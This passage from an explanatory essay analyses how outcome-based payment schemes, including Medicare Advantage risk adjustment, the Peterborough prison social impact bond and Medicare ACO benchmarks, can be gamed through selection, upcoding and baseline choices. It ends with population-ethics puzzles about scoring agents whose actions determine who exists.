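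A federal court struck down the 2023 provisions on procedural grounds, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026). On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed essentially the same policy again, for payments from 2018 onwards. CMS also wants to use smaller samples to calculate what insurers owe, according to The Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), which predicts further disputes over the plan. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. CMS estimates that the changes could recover about $9 billion for each payment year, as EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports.

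Audits cannot solve the whole problem, even with extrapolation. In the earlier example, the insurer received $4,700 too much for ten true diagnoses, and an auditor would approve all ten. An auditor would also find nothing wrong with a plan that accurately recorded cancer for every member in remission and enrolled nobody having chemotherapy.

### Paying for incentives instead of predictions

CMS's model is designed to predict spending. Brown and colleagues briefly summarise a 2000 argument by the economists Glazer and McGuire that this is the wrong goal. On that argument, a government that wants insurers to treat healthy and sick people fairly should choose the coefficients for the incentives they create, even if other coefficients would predict costs better.

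An invented example shows how the two aims can differ. Half the population is healthy and costs $4,000 per person, and the other half is sick and costs $12,000. The only recorded information is a diagnosis that appears for 80 per cent of sick people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. Under a predictive model, the insurer receives $10,400 for each person with the diagnosis and $5,600 for each person without it, which are the average costs of the two groups. It therefore receives an average of $9,440 per sick person, a loss of $2,560, and $6,560 per healthy person, a gain of $2,560.

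To remove this incentive, the government can choose payments that match the average cost of each type. Let $r_1$ be the payment with the diagnosis and $r_0$ the payment without it. They must satisfy

$$0.8r_1+0.2r_0=12{,}000,\qquad 0.2r_1+0.8r_0=4{,}000.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a difference of $8,000/0.6, or about $13,333, between the two payments.

| | Predictive payments | Payments set for incentives |
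|---|---|---|
| Payment with the diagnosis | $10,400 | $14,667 |
| Payment without it | $5,600 | $1,333 |
| Average margin on a sick person | −$2,560 | $0 |
| Average margin on a healthy person | +$2,560 | $0 |
| Gain from adding a false diagnosis | $4,800 | $13,333 |

The total cost to the government is the same in both columns. But with the payments in the second column, an insurer no longer gains by dropping a good cancer specialist or advertising at gyms, because both types of person are equally profitable on average. The payments have to exaggerate the cost difference between people with and without the diagnosis, because the diagnosis doesn't reliably identify who is sick.

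The last row shows the drawbacks of this solution. A false diagnosis becomes almost three times as valuable, and an insurer that can identify healthy people with the diagnosis gains $10,667 from each of them instead of $6,400. The solution therefore works best when insurers can attract types of people but cannot choose individuals or alter their records, though Medicare's insurers can clearly affect the records.

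A government that considers every incentive may therefore want to pay less for a diagnosis than its predicted cost. V28 moved in this direction by dropping the codes that are easiest to exploit. But insurers may then avoid people for whom those codes marked a real and expensive illness.

### Whether more predictors help

Adding a predictor can prevent one kind of selection but give insurers something new to upcode. In the three-type example, the government could divide cancer into two categories and pay 6 for a patient in remission and 13 for one having chemotherapy. No type of person would then be more profitable than another. But an insurer could now collect 7 more by recording a patient in remission as having chemotherapy, which would have gained it nothing under a single cancer category. This lie would be fairly easy to catch because chemotherapy generates bills for drugs and hospital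 visits, but a vague diagnosis that requires no treatment is much harder to check.

The reforms of 2004 and 2024 are consistent with this trade-off. Insurers could do little about a member's age or sex, but once diagnoses affected payments, they had a reason to look for more of them. Adding diagnoses made the formula more accurate, yet Brown and colleagues found no sign that overpayments fell. V28 instead removed codes, and MedPAC's estimate of the overpayment from coding fell from 10 to 4 per cent. According to KFF, MedPAC's estimates of favourable selection have stayed between 9 and 11 per cent for years. Removing weak predictors seems to have reduced upcoding without causing much more selection, although the 2026 figures are still projections.

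A useful predictor should add information about future costs and be difficult for the insurer to change. Answers from patient surveys may meet both conditions. CAHPR (2025), a research centre at Brown University, reports that adding people's descriptions of their own health to diagnosis codes made risk adjustment significantly more accurate. The government could ask people in private plans and in traditional Medicare the same questions. But if the survey determined payments, insurers would have a reason to influence the answers, which might then predict costs less accurately.

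KFF also lists drug claims and clinical data from electronic records as possible predictors. A prescription is harder to invent than a diagnosis, but paying more for people who take a drug would give insurers a reason to encourage its use. Test results leave less room for judgement, though an insurer could still order more tests for people likely to have abnormal results.

Some remedies do not require better predictions. MedPAC has proposed lowering the maximum payment for all plans, which would reduce overpayment without changing which members are the most profitable. Another option is two-sided reinsurance, in which the government shares losses on members who cost far more than predicted and insurers return some of the gains on those who cost far less. Suppose the government takes half of every gain and covers half of every loss in the three-type example. The insurer's gain on a cancer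 patient in remission falls from 3.5 to 1.75, less than the 2 it would spend to attract her, so selection is no longer profitable. However, an insurer that saves $1,000 by keeping someone out of hospital would also keep only $500. Sharing only extreme gains and losses would preserve more of the incentive to save, but insurers could still profit from smaller prediction errors.

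## Counterfactual baselines

The formula that pays Medicare's private plans predicts what each member would have cost in traditional Medicare. A funder can apply the same idea to outcomes by estimating how each client would have fared without the agent and crediting the agent only with the difference. That estimate is the counterfactual baseline. If client $i$ has outcome $y_i$ and baseline $b_i$, her gain is $y_i-b_i$, and the average gain for $n$ clients is

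$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-b_i).$$

The formula looks like the observed-minus-expected score used in risk adjustment, but the expected score there is based on people whom other agents served, while a counterfactual baseline describes people who went without the service. The job-training scores that failed to track trainees' gains lacked such a baseline.

The funder has to decide what "without" means. Suppose an agent raises a woman from 2 to 5, but another clinic would have raised her to 4. Her gain is three points compared with no care at all, and one point compared with the care she would otherwise have had. (For an AI agent, even "doing nothing" can be hard to define.)

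Nobody can observe how a client would have fared without the service she received, so the scorer must estimate it, and there are four main ways to do so.

| Baseline | Source of the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | Outcomes before some starting date | Credits the agent with everything else that has changed since |
| A comparison group | Similar people whom the agent did not serve | The two groups may differ in ways nobody recorded |
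| A randomised holdout | Eligible people who lose a lottery for the service | Some people go without, and small groups give noisy estimates |
| A model's prediction | A formula fitted to people without the service | The agent may be able to foresee the formula's errors |

### Subtracting a constant changes nothing

Suppose the scorer subtracts a fixed number $c$ from the served average $M$. An action that raises $M$ by half a point also raises $M-c$ by half a point, so the agent ranks its options as it did before, even if $c$ is an accurate estimate of how the original clients would have fared.

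In the running example, suppose that without the agent the easy clients would be at 8 and the hard clients at 3. The ten clients would then average 5.5.

| What the agent does | Served average | Served average minus 5.5 | Served average minus the same people's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves all ten clients | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drops two hard clients | 6.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Drops all five hard clients | 8 | 2.5 | 0 |
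| Drops all five easy clients | 4 | −1.5 | 1 |

With a constant baseline, the agent gets its highest score by dropping every hard client, although it then helps nobody. The scorer can correct this by calculating the baseline over the same people as the served average. Dropping the hard clients then also removes their low baselines, so the score falls to zero.

A funder may also adjust a constant baseline for outside events, such as a recession. This is fairer to the agent, but the adjustment doesn't depend on whom the agent serves, so the selection incentive remains.

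If agents can refuse to be scored, the size of the constant affects who takes part. A generous baseline attracts agents who would beat it without changing anything, and a strict one drives away agents who could have improved.

### Averaging gains still rewards selection

The last row of the table shows a different problem. The hard clients gain one point each and the easy clients gain nothing, so dropping the easy ones doubles the average gain from 0.5 to 1 while the total gain stays at five points.

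If $G$ is the average gain across $n$ clients, dropping a client whose own gain is $g$ changes the average by $(G-g)/(n-1)$. The agent therefore benefits from dropping anyone who gains less than average, even someone it is helping. Suppose it also raises each easy client from 8 to 8.2. Dropping all five of them removes one point of total wellbeing but raises the average gain from 0.6 to 1. Admitting someone who would gain 0.3 also lowers the average.

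Scoring the agent on the total gain removes this incentive, because each client who benefits adds to the total. Dividing the total by a number the agent cannot change, such as the number of people on a closed list, works equally well. If the agent drops someone on the list and she returns to her baseline, she adds zero to the total but still counts in the denominator. If she ends up below her baseline because she had relied on the service, her gain is negative.

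The average baseline of a closed list is constant because the list's membership never changes, so subtracting it adds no protection against selection beyond what the list already gives. The subtraction is still necessary if the funder wants to pay only for improvements the agent caused, because it removes what would have happened anyway.

When an agent with limited places is scored on the total, it will also choose the people who gain most. If our agent has room for five clients, it scores higher by serving the hard ones. A funder will usually want this, but may not if the people in greatest need would gain little. For example, someone who could rise from 1 to 1.5 would lose her place to someone who could rise from 6 to 7.

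### Exploiting errors in the baseline

Suppose a model predicts that every hard client would reach 3 without help, but the agent meets one who would reach 5 by himself. Enrolling him adds two points to the total gain even if the agent does nothing for him. An agent that can find many such people can keep raising its score this way, so an inaccurate baseline is more dangerous when the agent is scored on total gain.

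A randomised holdout prevents the agent from taking credit for people who would have done well anyway, if the lottery takes place after the agent has chosen its applicants. If the agent recruits 200 people who would all reach 5 unaided and the scorer withholds the service from 100 of them at random, both groups average 5 and the estimated gain is zero. The agent can still select people who will gain more than others.

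The estimate may be too noisy to use for payment. If outcomes have a standard deviation of two points, comparing 100 served people with 100 unserved ones gives a margin of error of about 0.55 points, so the scorer could not distinguish a gain of half a point from none. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points requires about 770 people in each group. Refusing the service to that many people who want it is easier to justify when there are too few places for everyone.

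An agent can also raise its score by making the baseline worse. Lowering the holdout group's outcomes by half a point raises the measured gain as much as improving the clients' outcomes by half a point. A job centre could do this by persuading local employers to hire only its own trainees. A comparison group in a distant town is safer from interference, but local conditions there are more likely to differ from the clients' own.

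### The Peterborough prison bond

In September 2010 Britain's Ministry of Justice launched a scheme at Peterborough prison that combined a fixed cohort, intention-to-treat accounting and a matched comparison group. It was the world's first social impact bond, a contract in which private investors fund a service and are repaid, with a return, only if it works. The investors paid for the One Service, whose caseworkers and volunteers supported men serving sentences of less than a year, before their release and for up to 12 months afterwards.

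*Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Cave, Williams and colleagues, 2012) describes how the contract would measure success. A cohort closed when about 1,000 different men had left the prison after short sentences, or after 24 months if fewer had. Each eligible man was supposed to count whether or not he used the One Service, which was voluntary. The service therefore could not improve its result by working only with men who were unlikely to reoffend.

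The outcome was the number of times courts reconvicted a man for offences committed in the year after his release, with six more months allowed for cases to finish. Counting every reconviction, rather than only whether a man was reconvicted at all, gives staff a reason to keep helping him after the first one, because preventing another still improves the result.

The assessors used propensity score matching to estimate how many reconvictions there would have been without the service. They used a regression to estimate each released prisoner's probability of having come from Peterborough, based on features such as his age, nationality and criminal record. They then matched each Peterborough man with ten men from other prisons who had similar probabilities.

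Investors would receive an early payment if any cohort had at least 10 per cent fewer reconvictions than its comparison group. Otherwise, they would receive payment at the end if the reduction across all cohorts was at least 7.5 per cent.

Jolliffe and Hedderman (2014) reported the first result in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond*. The 936 Peterborough men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, and the comparison group had 155. This 8.4 per cent reduction was too small for an early payment, which would have required about 23 fewer reconvictions than the men had.

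Of 1,034 men who met the criteria, 98 were missing from the analysis. Fifty-seven were missing mostly because the ministry could not find a police record or the offence that had led to the sentence. The other 41 were missing because the prison had given incorrect data to Social Finance, the organisation that raised the investment, so the One Service did not know about them. Social Finance argued that it should not be held responsible for men it had not known about. The ministry at first thought that Social Finance should have dealt with the error, but later agreed to leave the 41 out. The assessors declined to rule on the question, which they considered a contractual matter.

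Strict intention-to-treat accounting would have included the 41 men, since a service that fails to find its clients has not helped them. Including them would have made little difference in this case. If they had been reconvicted as often as the comparison group, the reduction would have been about 8.1 per cent.

More worryingly, Social Finance supplied the evidence that brought 30 other men into the cohort. Jolliffe and Hedderman did not see reconviction data while building the comparison group, but Social Finance might have known how some of its own clients were doing. If none of the 30 had been reconvicted, the reduction would have fallen to about 5.4 per cent without them. There is no evidence that Social Finance chose them for this reason, but a contract should not let a party with money at stake decide which gaps in the records to fill.

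### A new definition and the final payment

The rule for entering the first cohort had a flaw that worked against the investors. A man released from another prison during the cohort period was normally eligible for the comparison group, but if he reoffended and served a short sentence at Peterborough, he moved into the Peterborough group. Men who return to prison quickly tend to have many reconvictions, and they affected the Peterborough group's average more because that group was smaller.

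A review commissioned by the ministry recommended assigning each man in the second cohort to a group according to the first prison that released him during the period, so that his later offences could no longer determine which group he was in. Under this definition, the second cohort had 9.7 per cent fewer reconvictions than its comparison group, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. The weighted average reduction for the two cohorts was 9.0 per cent, so the investors were paid.

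The ministry had planned a third cohort, but national reforms introduced compulsory supervision for all prisoners with short sentences. The ministry paid the One Service a fee to continue for a year and did not include the men served that year in the result.

The change of definition may have determined whether the investors were paid. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, recalculated both cohorts under each definition, using only prisons that appeared in both comparison groups.

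| | Reduction under the old definition | Reduction under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Second cohort | 6.7% | 12.7% |

A simple average of the two cohorts is about 6.9 per cent under the old definition and 10 per cent under the new one, on either side of the 7.5 per cent threshold. Dorsett warns against comparing these figures directly with the official ones, because the comparison prisons differ. The two estimates for the second cohort did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The new definition was better in principle, and the matching used data without reoffending records, so the change does not look like manipulation. But when payment depends on a fixed threshold, even a reasonable choice about whom to count can change the payment by a large amount.

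### Doubts about the matching

Matching can only account for recorded characteristics. Before matching, the Peterborough men were less likely to reoffend than men from other prisons. They had committed their first offence at an average age of 20.4, compared with 18.5 elsewhere, and had fewer previous convictions. Matching removed these differences, but Jolliffe and Hedderman acknowledge that it could not remove unmeasured ones. For instance, they could not include where the men lived in the matching, because this would have almost completely determined which prison each man came from.

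Straight Statistics' *Peterborough Prison*, a critique written before any results were available, pointed out that the men's records did not show opiate dependence, a strong predictor of reoffending. The number of previous prison sentences may be a reasonable substitute. The scheme's organisers had also chosen Peterborough deliberately rather than at random.

A trial run on prisoners released in 2008, two years before the One Service began, suggests that this could matter. After matching, Peterborough men averaged 1.64 reconvictions and the comparison group 1.71, a difference of about 4 per cent. If that gap persisted, it would account for half of the first cohort's reduction. But the 2008 gap was small enough to be due to chance, and the ministry's review found no change that clearly improved the matching.

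Chance could also have produced much of the later result. Dorsett's estimate for the first cohort had a confidence interval from a 17 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. When he and a colleague tried to reproduce the official figure of 8.4 per cent, they got 2.6 per cent. They did not have the original code, and the two figures were not significantly different, but only the official figure is above 7.5 per cent. Straight Statistics calculated that a service which truly reduced reconvictions by 10 per cent would have only an even chance of earning the early payment for a cohort of 1,000.

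Straight Statistics also identified ways to lower the count without reducing crime. The contract counted court appearances instead of offences, so courts could lower the count by dealing with new charges at a hearing already scheduled. Police could lower it by giving a man a fixed penalty, which avoided a court appearance. The One Service controlled neither decision, which made deliberate gaming harder, though people who wanted the scheme to succeed might still have influenced those decisions.

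It proposed randomising prisons instead. Of 25 suitable prisons, five would get the new service, five would get the same amount of extra money to spend as they wished, and 15 would continue as before. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the service was better than giving prisons more money, which the Peterborough scheme could not show.

### Higher payments for harder cases

Britain's Work Programme, a national scheme for unemployed people in the same decade, relied on payment rates instead of a comparison group. It paid contractors when people found lasting work, and paid more for groups considered harder to place. The higher payments did not stop "creaming and parking", in which contractors focus on the people closest to finding a job and do very little for the rest.

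Suppose a contractor receives £6,000 for each person in a group who finds work. One member has a 70 per cent chance of finding a job without help. Another has a 10 per cent chance, which £1,000 of support would raise to 20 per cent. The contractor can expect £4,200 from the first person without doing anything. Supporting the second would bring in only another £600 on average, which is less than the support costs, so the contractor will "park" her, giving her little or no help. Doubling the fee would make it worthwhile to support her, but it would also double the payment for a job that the first person would probably have found anyway.

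Paying only for jobs above a baseline would not automatically help her, because supporting her would still cost the contractor £1,000 and earn it £600. But the funder would save the £4,200 and could afford to pay more for each additional job. At £12,000 per additional job, the contractor would earn £1,200 for supporting her and nothing for the person who needed no help.

The One Service could also have parked the men who were hardest to help, giving them little support. But their reconvictions would still have counted against it, and a man likely to be reconvicted several times offered the most room for improvement.

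### Doctors paid against a spending benchmark

Medicare uses baselines on a much larger scale. An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of doctors, and sometimes hospitals, that takes responsibility for the total cost of its patients' care. Medicare assigns patients, without enrolment, to the ACO whose clinicians provide most of their primary care, and many never find out. Medicare still pays for each service, but if spending per patient falls below a benchmark and the quality of care is good enough, the ACO receives a share of the savings.

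The largest ACO scheme, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, began in 2012. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (June 2026) projects that the program will cover 45 per cent of people in traditional Medicare this year.

The benchmark was originally the ACO's own past spending per patient, increased in line with national spending growth. If an ACO drops a medical practice, Medicare recalculates the benchmark from the past spending of the remaining practices. This follows the rule that the baseline must describe the same people as the outcome. Suppose an ACO has two equal-sized practices that cost $8,000 and $12,000 per patient. Dropping the expensive one lowers average spending from $10,000 to $8,000 but also lowers the benchmark by the same amount.

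The protection is weaker inside a practice. An ACO could encourage costly patients to go elsewhere, or have a doctor with many costly patients bill through a practice outside the ACO.

*Use of Preventive Care Services and Hospitalization Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that ACOs can leave the programme without penalty and that 30 per cent left within five years. According to *Exit Rates of Accountable Care Organizations That Serve High Proportions of Beneficiaries*, an ACO was less likely to leave if it had earned a bonus the year before, and more likely if its patients were sicker. The programme's average result covers only the ACOs still in it, so it can improve when unsuccessful ones leave.

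### The dispute over departing doctors

In 2019 Adam Markovitz, Andrew Ryan and colleagues argued that selection might explain all of the programme's apparent savings. In a conventional analysis of Medicare records up to 2014, they estimated that ACOs reduced spending by $118 per patient per quarter, or 5 per cent. But doctors whose patients' costs were in the top 1 per cent had a 30 per cent chance of leaving, compared with 14 per cent for a doctor whose patients had typical costs.

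To allow for this, the researchers used the share of nearby doctors who belonged to ACOs as a substitute for random assignment. This share affects a patient's chance of being in an ACO but supposedly has no other effect on her spending. The estimate changed from a saving to an increase of $5 per quarter, with a 95 per cent interval from a saving of $51 to an increase of $62.

They also looked at hip fractures, which an ACO is unlikely to prevent. The conventional analysis showed fewer fractures among ACO patients, which suggests these patients were already healthier. The analysis based on nearby doctors showed no such difference.

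McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues replied in *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* that earlier studies, including their own, had already dealt with departures by using intention-to-treat accounting, which keeps each ACO's original doctors or practices in its group even if they later leave. Those studies found savings of about 1.1 per cent, far below the 5 per cent from which Markovitz and colleagues had started.

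According to the reply, the 5 per cent figure was misleading because the model behind it did not account for differences between ACOs and other practices that existed before the programme began. When Markovitz and colleagues allowed for such differences and kept each ACO's practices constant, their estimate fell to $66 per quarter, or 2.8 per cent. Adding controls for individual patients and doctors then raised the estimate in some versions and lowered it in others. If selection had produced the savings, these controls should have reduced them consistently.

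McWilliams and colleagues also doubt the comparison based on nearby doctors. A patient who changes doctor can change the share of ACO doctors around her, so an ACO that pushes patients out can affect a measure meant to be independent of the ACO. The method also implied that ACOs which joined in 2013 and 2014 had increased spending by $588 to $1,276 per patient per year, which seems implausible. It gave the most weight to large hospital systems, which earlier research had found to save little as ACOs.

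Departures alone are poor evidence of selection, because patients and doctors also move between practices that have no ACO contract. McWilliams and colleagues found that high-risk patients also switched more often in large medical groups outside the programme. These patients see many doctors, so the one who provides most of their primary care changes more often. In McWilliams and colleagues' own data, the share of patients with a history of hip fracture did not change in ACOs relative to other practices.

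The two sides' estimates are closer than the argument suggests. Average spending was $2,341 per quarter, so a saving of 1.1 per cent is about $26, well within the interval that Markovitz and colleagues reported. Their result is consistent with a small saving or none. McWilliams and colleagues were defending their own research, but their criticism of the 5 per cent figure is convincing, and holding membership constant deals with departures more directly. Michigan Medicine reports that Ryan still wants more safeguards against selective departures, while Markovitz suggests introducing future programmes at random or in phases, which would make such disputes easier to settle.

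Selection may have grown since then. Bonuses per patient rose by 1 per cent between 2013 and 2017 but by 148 per cent between 2017 and 2020. MedPAC cites studies that attribute at least part of the increase to favourable selection and more intensive coding. It considers it unclear whether the programme still saves money after Medicare has paid the bonuses.

Recalculating the benchmark when practices leave does not prevent this kind of selection. Suppose a practice cost $10,000 per patient in the past because of a few unusually expensive cases, and its doctors expect costs of $9,000 next year. An ACO that includes the practice appears to save $1,000 per patient without doing anything. MedPAC warns that ACOs can choose their practices and doctors to appear to perform better "without actually changing cost or quality outcomes of individual beneficiaries". Recording more diagnoses can also raise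 an ACO's benchmark by up to 3 per cent, on top of any increase due to its patients' age and other demographic features.

### Poor base years

When the baseline is an agent's own past, the agent benefits from having done badly. If our agent's clients usually average 6 but it lets them slip to 5.5 in the base year, it can bring them back to 6 the next year and claim a gain of half a point.

An agent can do this without intending to. A better year will usually follow a base year that was bad by chance. Job-training centres could likewise benefit from trainees whose low incomes were only temporary.

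ACOs that start out inefficient earn bonuses more often. Srivastava, Shay and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses*, studied 402 ACOs that stayed in the programme for at least four years. They compared each ACO's first-year spending with the spending a model predicted for its patients. In the fourth year, 59 per cent of the least efficient quarter earned a bonus, compared with 32 per cent of the most efficient quarter. The least efficient quarter also had a larger average bonus, at $399 per patient compared with $226.

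This is partly what Medicare wants, because inefficient ACOs have the most waste to cut. But the study cannot distinguish ACOs that cut waste from those whose costs would have fallen anyway. This pattern can also seem unfair. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of two ACOs with identical patients. One spends $15,000 per patient against a benchmark of $20,000 and earns a bonus, while the other continues to spend $6,000, does not beat its own benchmark, and earns nothing.

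### The ratchet

Success can also make later success harder if the funder keeps updating the baseline. Let $y_t$ be the agent's result in year $t$. If each year's baseline is the previous year's result, the scores over $T$ years add up to

$$(y_1-y_0)+(y_2-y_1)+\dots+(y_T-y_{T-1})=y_T-y_0.$$

A permanent improvement of one point therefore earns one point only once. If the baseline instead stays at $y_0$, the same improvement earns one point every year. Economists call the tightening of targets after good results the ratchet effect.

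Suppose an ACO cuts annual spending from $10,000 to $9,500 per patient by hiring care coordinators at a cost of $100 per patient. If it keeps half the savings, it earns a bonus of $250 per patient each year and makes a profit of $150. When Medicare resets the benchmark to $9,500, the bonus disappears but the ACO still has to pay the coordinators. It would then be better off dismissing them or leaving the programme. An ACO that finds a new way to save money shortly before a reset also has a reason to delay using it until after the reset, when it can collect the bonus for longer.

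Freezing the baseline removes the ratchet but makes a bad base year more valuable to agents. Lowering $y_0$ by a point and then recovering earns one extra point in total under the yearly update, but one extra point every year under a frozen baseline. The funder can prevent deliberate underperformance by using years that ended before anyone knew about the scheme, but this works only once, because agents will know which years are likely to count towards any later baseline.

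### Regional and frozen benchmarks

In 2017, Medicare began including average regional spending in its benchmarks to make the programme more attractive to efficient ACOs. This gives less weight to a group's own past spending, so it matters more which groups choose to join. Suppose average spending in a region is $10,000 per patient, and two groups of doctors with similar patients have always spent $9,000 and $11,000. If the benchmark is the regional average, the cheaper group can join without changing anything, and Medicare will pay it half of the $1,000 difference, or $500 per patient, for no improvement. The more expensive group will stay out unless it can make large cuts.

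MedPAC reports that most participants are now groups that already performed well compared with their local average. It adds that Medicare has since improved the incentives for groups with high past spending to join.

The regional adjustment has not clearly narrowed the gap in bonuses between the least and most efficient ACOs that joined. Srivastava and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the least efficient quarter and 24 per cent of the most efficient quarter earned bonuses before 2017, compared with 61 and 45 per cent from 2017 to 2020. The gap narrowed by about four percentage points, but the range of uncertainty ran from a narrowing of 23 points to a widening of 15.

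Srivastava and colleagues suggest an administrative benchmark, which starts from past spending and grows at a rate set by policy. An ACO's later savings would not lower its benchmark, and benchmarks could grow more slowly for inefficient ACOs than for efficient ones, so that they gradually converged. Medicare has moved partly in this direction by including a growth rate set in advance when it updates its benchmarks. From 2027 it will also test the LEAD model, which has ten-year contracts that keep the same historical baseline throughout. This should encourage long-term investment, but any error in the baseline will also last for ten years.

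Another model, planned for 2028, will ask organisations to bid for responsibility for everyone in a geographic area who is in traditional Medicare and not assigned to an ACO. The winning bid will become the spending target for four years, adjusted for growth in Medicare spending. An organisation will not be able to get a higher target by having overspent in the past, because a more efficient competitor could underbid it. It will also remain responsible for a patient if it steers her to another local doctor, although it might still gain if she moved away or joined an ACO.

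## Actions that determine who will exist

When a government makes its roads safer, some of the people it saves later have children, and many of those children have children too. The philosopher Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that these descendants' total wellbeing is generally much larger than that of the people saved, yet he knew of no economist who had counted it when valuing road safety. In effect, economists value safer roads using a fixed cohort, the people who are already alive.

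An agent can therefore affect who will exist without intending to, and none of the four remedies allows for this. Each assumes that the scorer can list the people who count, or compare their outcomes, independently of what the agent does. The members of a fixed cohort must be listed before the agent acts, and intention-to-treat accounting requires people who can be assigned. A counterfactual baseline requires the outcome the same person would have had without the agent, and someone who exists only because of the agent has no such outcome. Risk adjustment can predict a newborn's outcome from her recorded features. But if she does as well as predicted, the gap between her observed and expected outcomes is zero, whether the model predicted 7 or 1.

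### Ten newcomers and a closed list

Suppose our agent can create ten people without affecting its ten clients. A life has zero wellbeing if it is as good for the person as a life with no experiences.

| What the agent does | Average of the original ten | Average of everyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates nobody | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Creates ten people who live at 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 130 |
| Creates ten people who live at 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 70 |

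If average welfare is 6, an agent scored on the average of everyone can raise its score by creating people with a welfare of 7. Fixing the list of clients before the agent acts removes this incentive, because newcomers no longer affect the score. It also removes any incentive to care whether newcomers live at 7 or at 1. Suppose the list has ten clients, and raising ten newcomers from 1 to 7 would lower one client's welfare by 0.1. The agent's score would fall from 6 to 5.99, so it would leave the newcomers at 1.

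The argument for fixing the cohort has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scorer can complete the list before the agent acts.
2. Nothing the agent does can add a name or remove one.
3. The score depends only on how the people on the list fare.
4. Therefore, the agent gains nothing by choosing who will exist.

A scorer can complete a list of people alive today, and the names on it will stay the same provided the scorer enters a value for members who die. But nobody can yet list everyone who will live in a district in 2050, because the agent's actions may help determine who is born there.

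The third premise is true by design, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because newcomers can affect the people on the list. If each newcomer becomes a servant who makes one client half a point better off, the agent scores 6.5 by creating ten people whose own wellbeing is 1. The premises support only the narrower conclusion that the agent gains nothing from the newcomers' own wellbeing. Whether a funder should want this is a moral question on which philosophers disagree.

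Rolling cohorts do not avoid the question. If a new list opens every January for everyone alive, the agent has a reason to help newcomers once they are on it. But creating people at 7 then raises next year's average to 6.5, so the incentive to create them returns. If the list excludes people until they are born, the agent may also wait too long to help them. Suppose it could prevent a harm to all ten newcomers before their conception, at a loss of one point to its clients, or repair it after their birth, at a loss of 20. It would decline to prevent the harm this year, then give up 20 points to repair it next year.

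### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson makes the strongest case for ignoring possible people. In an example from his paper *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the king of Fervia announces that the Fervians' general happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average will rise, but no current Fervian will be any happier. Narveson calls the announcement a fraud, because "Fervians" means one group before the change and another afterwards. In the terms used for hospitals and schools, the king is passing off a composition effect as an improvement.

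Narveson thinks a couple make the same mistake if they argue that they ought to have a child because she would raise average happiness. Her birth does not directly increase anyone else's happiness, and it does not increase hers, because there was no earlier time at which she was less happy.

His second argument is about what breaks a duty. If parents have a duty to make their children as happy as possible, a couple without children have not broken it, because there is no child they have failed. But a couple who knowingly have a child whose life will be miserable do break a duty to prevent misery, because their child suffers and they could have prevented it. Narveson compares this with promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many as possible so that we can keep them. He later summed up his position in a sentence that Broome quotes: "We are in favour of making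 people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) defines a related position, the prior-existence view. On this view, an act is right if it does the most good for people who already exist or will exist whatever the agent decides. The total view also counts the wellbeing of people who will exist only because of the decision.

A closed list of living people resembles the prior-existence view but leaves out more people. Under the prior-existence view, a child due next month counts if nothing the agent does will prevent her birth, but she is not on a list closed today. The list also lacks Narveson's safeguard against misery. If the ten newcomers lived at −5, much worse than no experience at all, the score would still be 6.

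The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is a strong reason not to create a life that will foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create one just because it would be worth living. Frick (2014) defends this view in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks every attempt to defend it has failed, and concludes that we have a lot of reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives.

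Narveson's supporters want to avoid conclusions like Pummer's. If possible people count, an agent could justify imposing almost any sacrifice on its present clients by creating enough happy newcomers. A closed list prevents this because the newcomers' happiness doesn't count.

### The non-identity problem

The prior-existence view has a problem when an agent's choice changes which people will exist. Singer retells an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit about two women. The first is three months pregnant, and the fetus has a defect that will lower the child's quality of life unless she takes a harmless pill. The second is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same defect, and no treatment will help. If she waits three months, her child will not have the defect, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The scores in the table are invented.

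| | If she does nothing | If she takes the pill or waits | Gain for a particular child |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | Ann lives at 5 | Ann lives at 8 | 3 |
| Second woman | Beth lives at 5 | Clare lives at 8 | Undefined |

It seems equally wrong for the first woman to refuse the pill and for the second to refuse to wait. But Beth cannot complain that her mother made her worse off, because Beth would not have existed if her mother had waited. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

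Person-by-person baselines also fail here. Beth's gain is her outcome minus the outcome she would have had otherwise, but she would not otherwise have existed, so her gain is undefined. If the scorer leaves out undefined gains, the second woman scores zero whether or not she waits. If the scorer instead counts non-existence as zero, she scores 5 for having Beth and 8 for having Clare, which ranks the two choices correctly. But the scorer has then adopted the total view, which credits her with the whole value of her child's life, so having another child whose life has a value of 1 would earn her another point.

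Larger policies can change who makes up a whole population. Singer adapts another of Parfit's cases to compare two responses to climate change, Business As Usual and Sustainability. Under Sustainability, people would travel less and work in different industries, so they would meet different partners and have different children. By the twenty-third century, the people alive under one policy would not have existed under the other. Those born under Business As Usual would have worse lives than the people who could have existed instead, but still lives worth living. Since Business As Usual is slightly better for people alive now, the prior-existence view favours it. Singer therefore considers that view "clearly not adequate".

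The example also shows that the prior-existence view protects few future people. Like the group of patients who would survive under either treatment, the group who will exist under every option depends on which options the agent has. If each option leads to different conceptions, the group soon contains almost no one except people already alive or in the womb.

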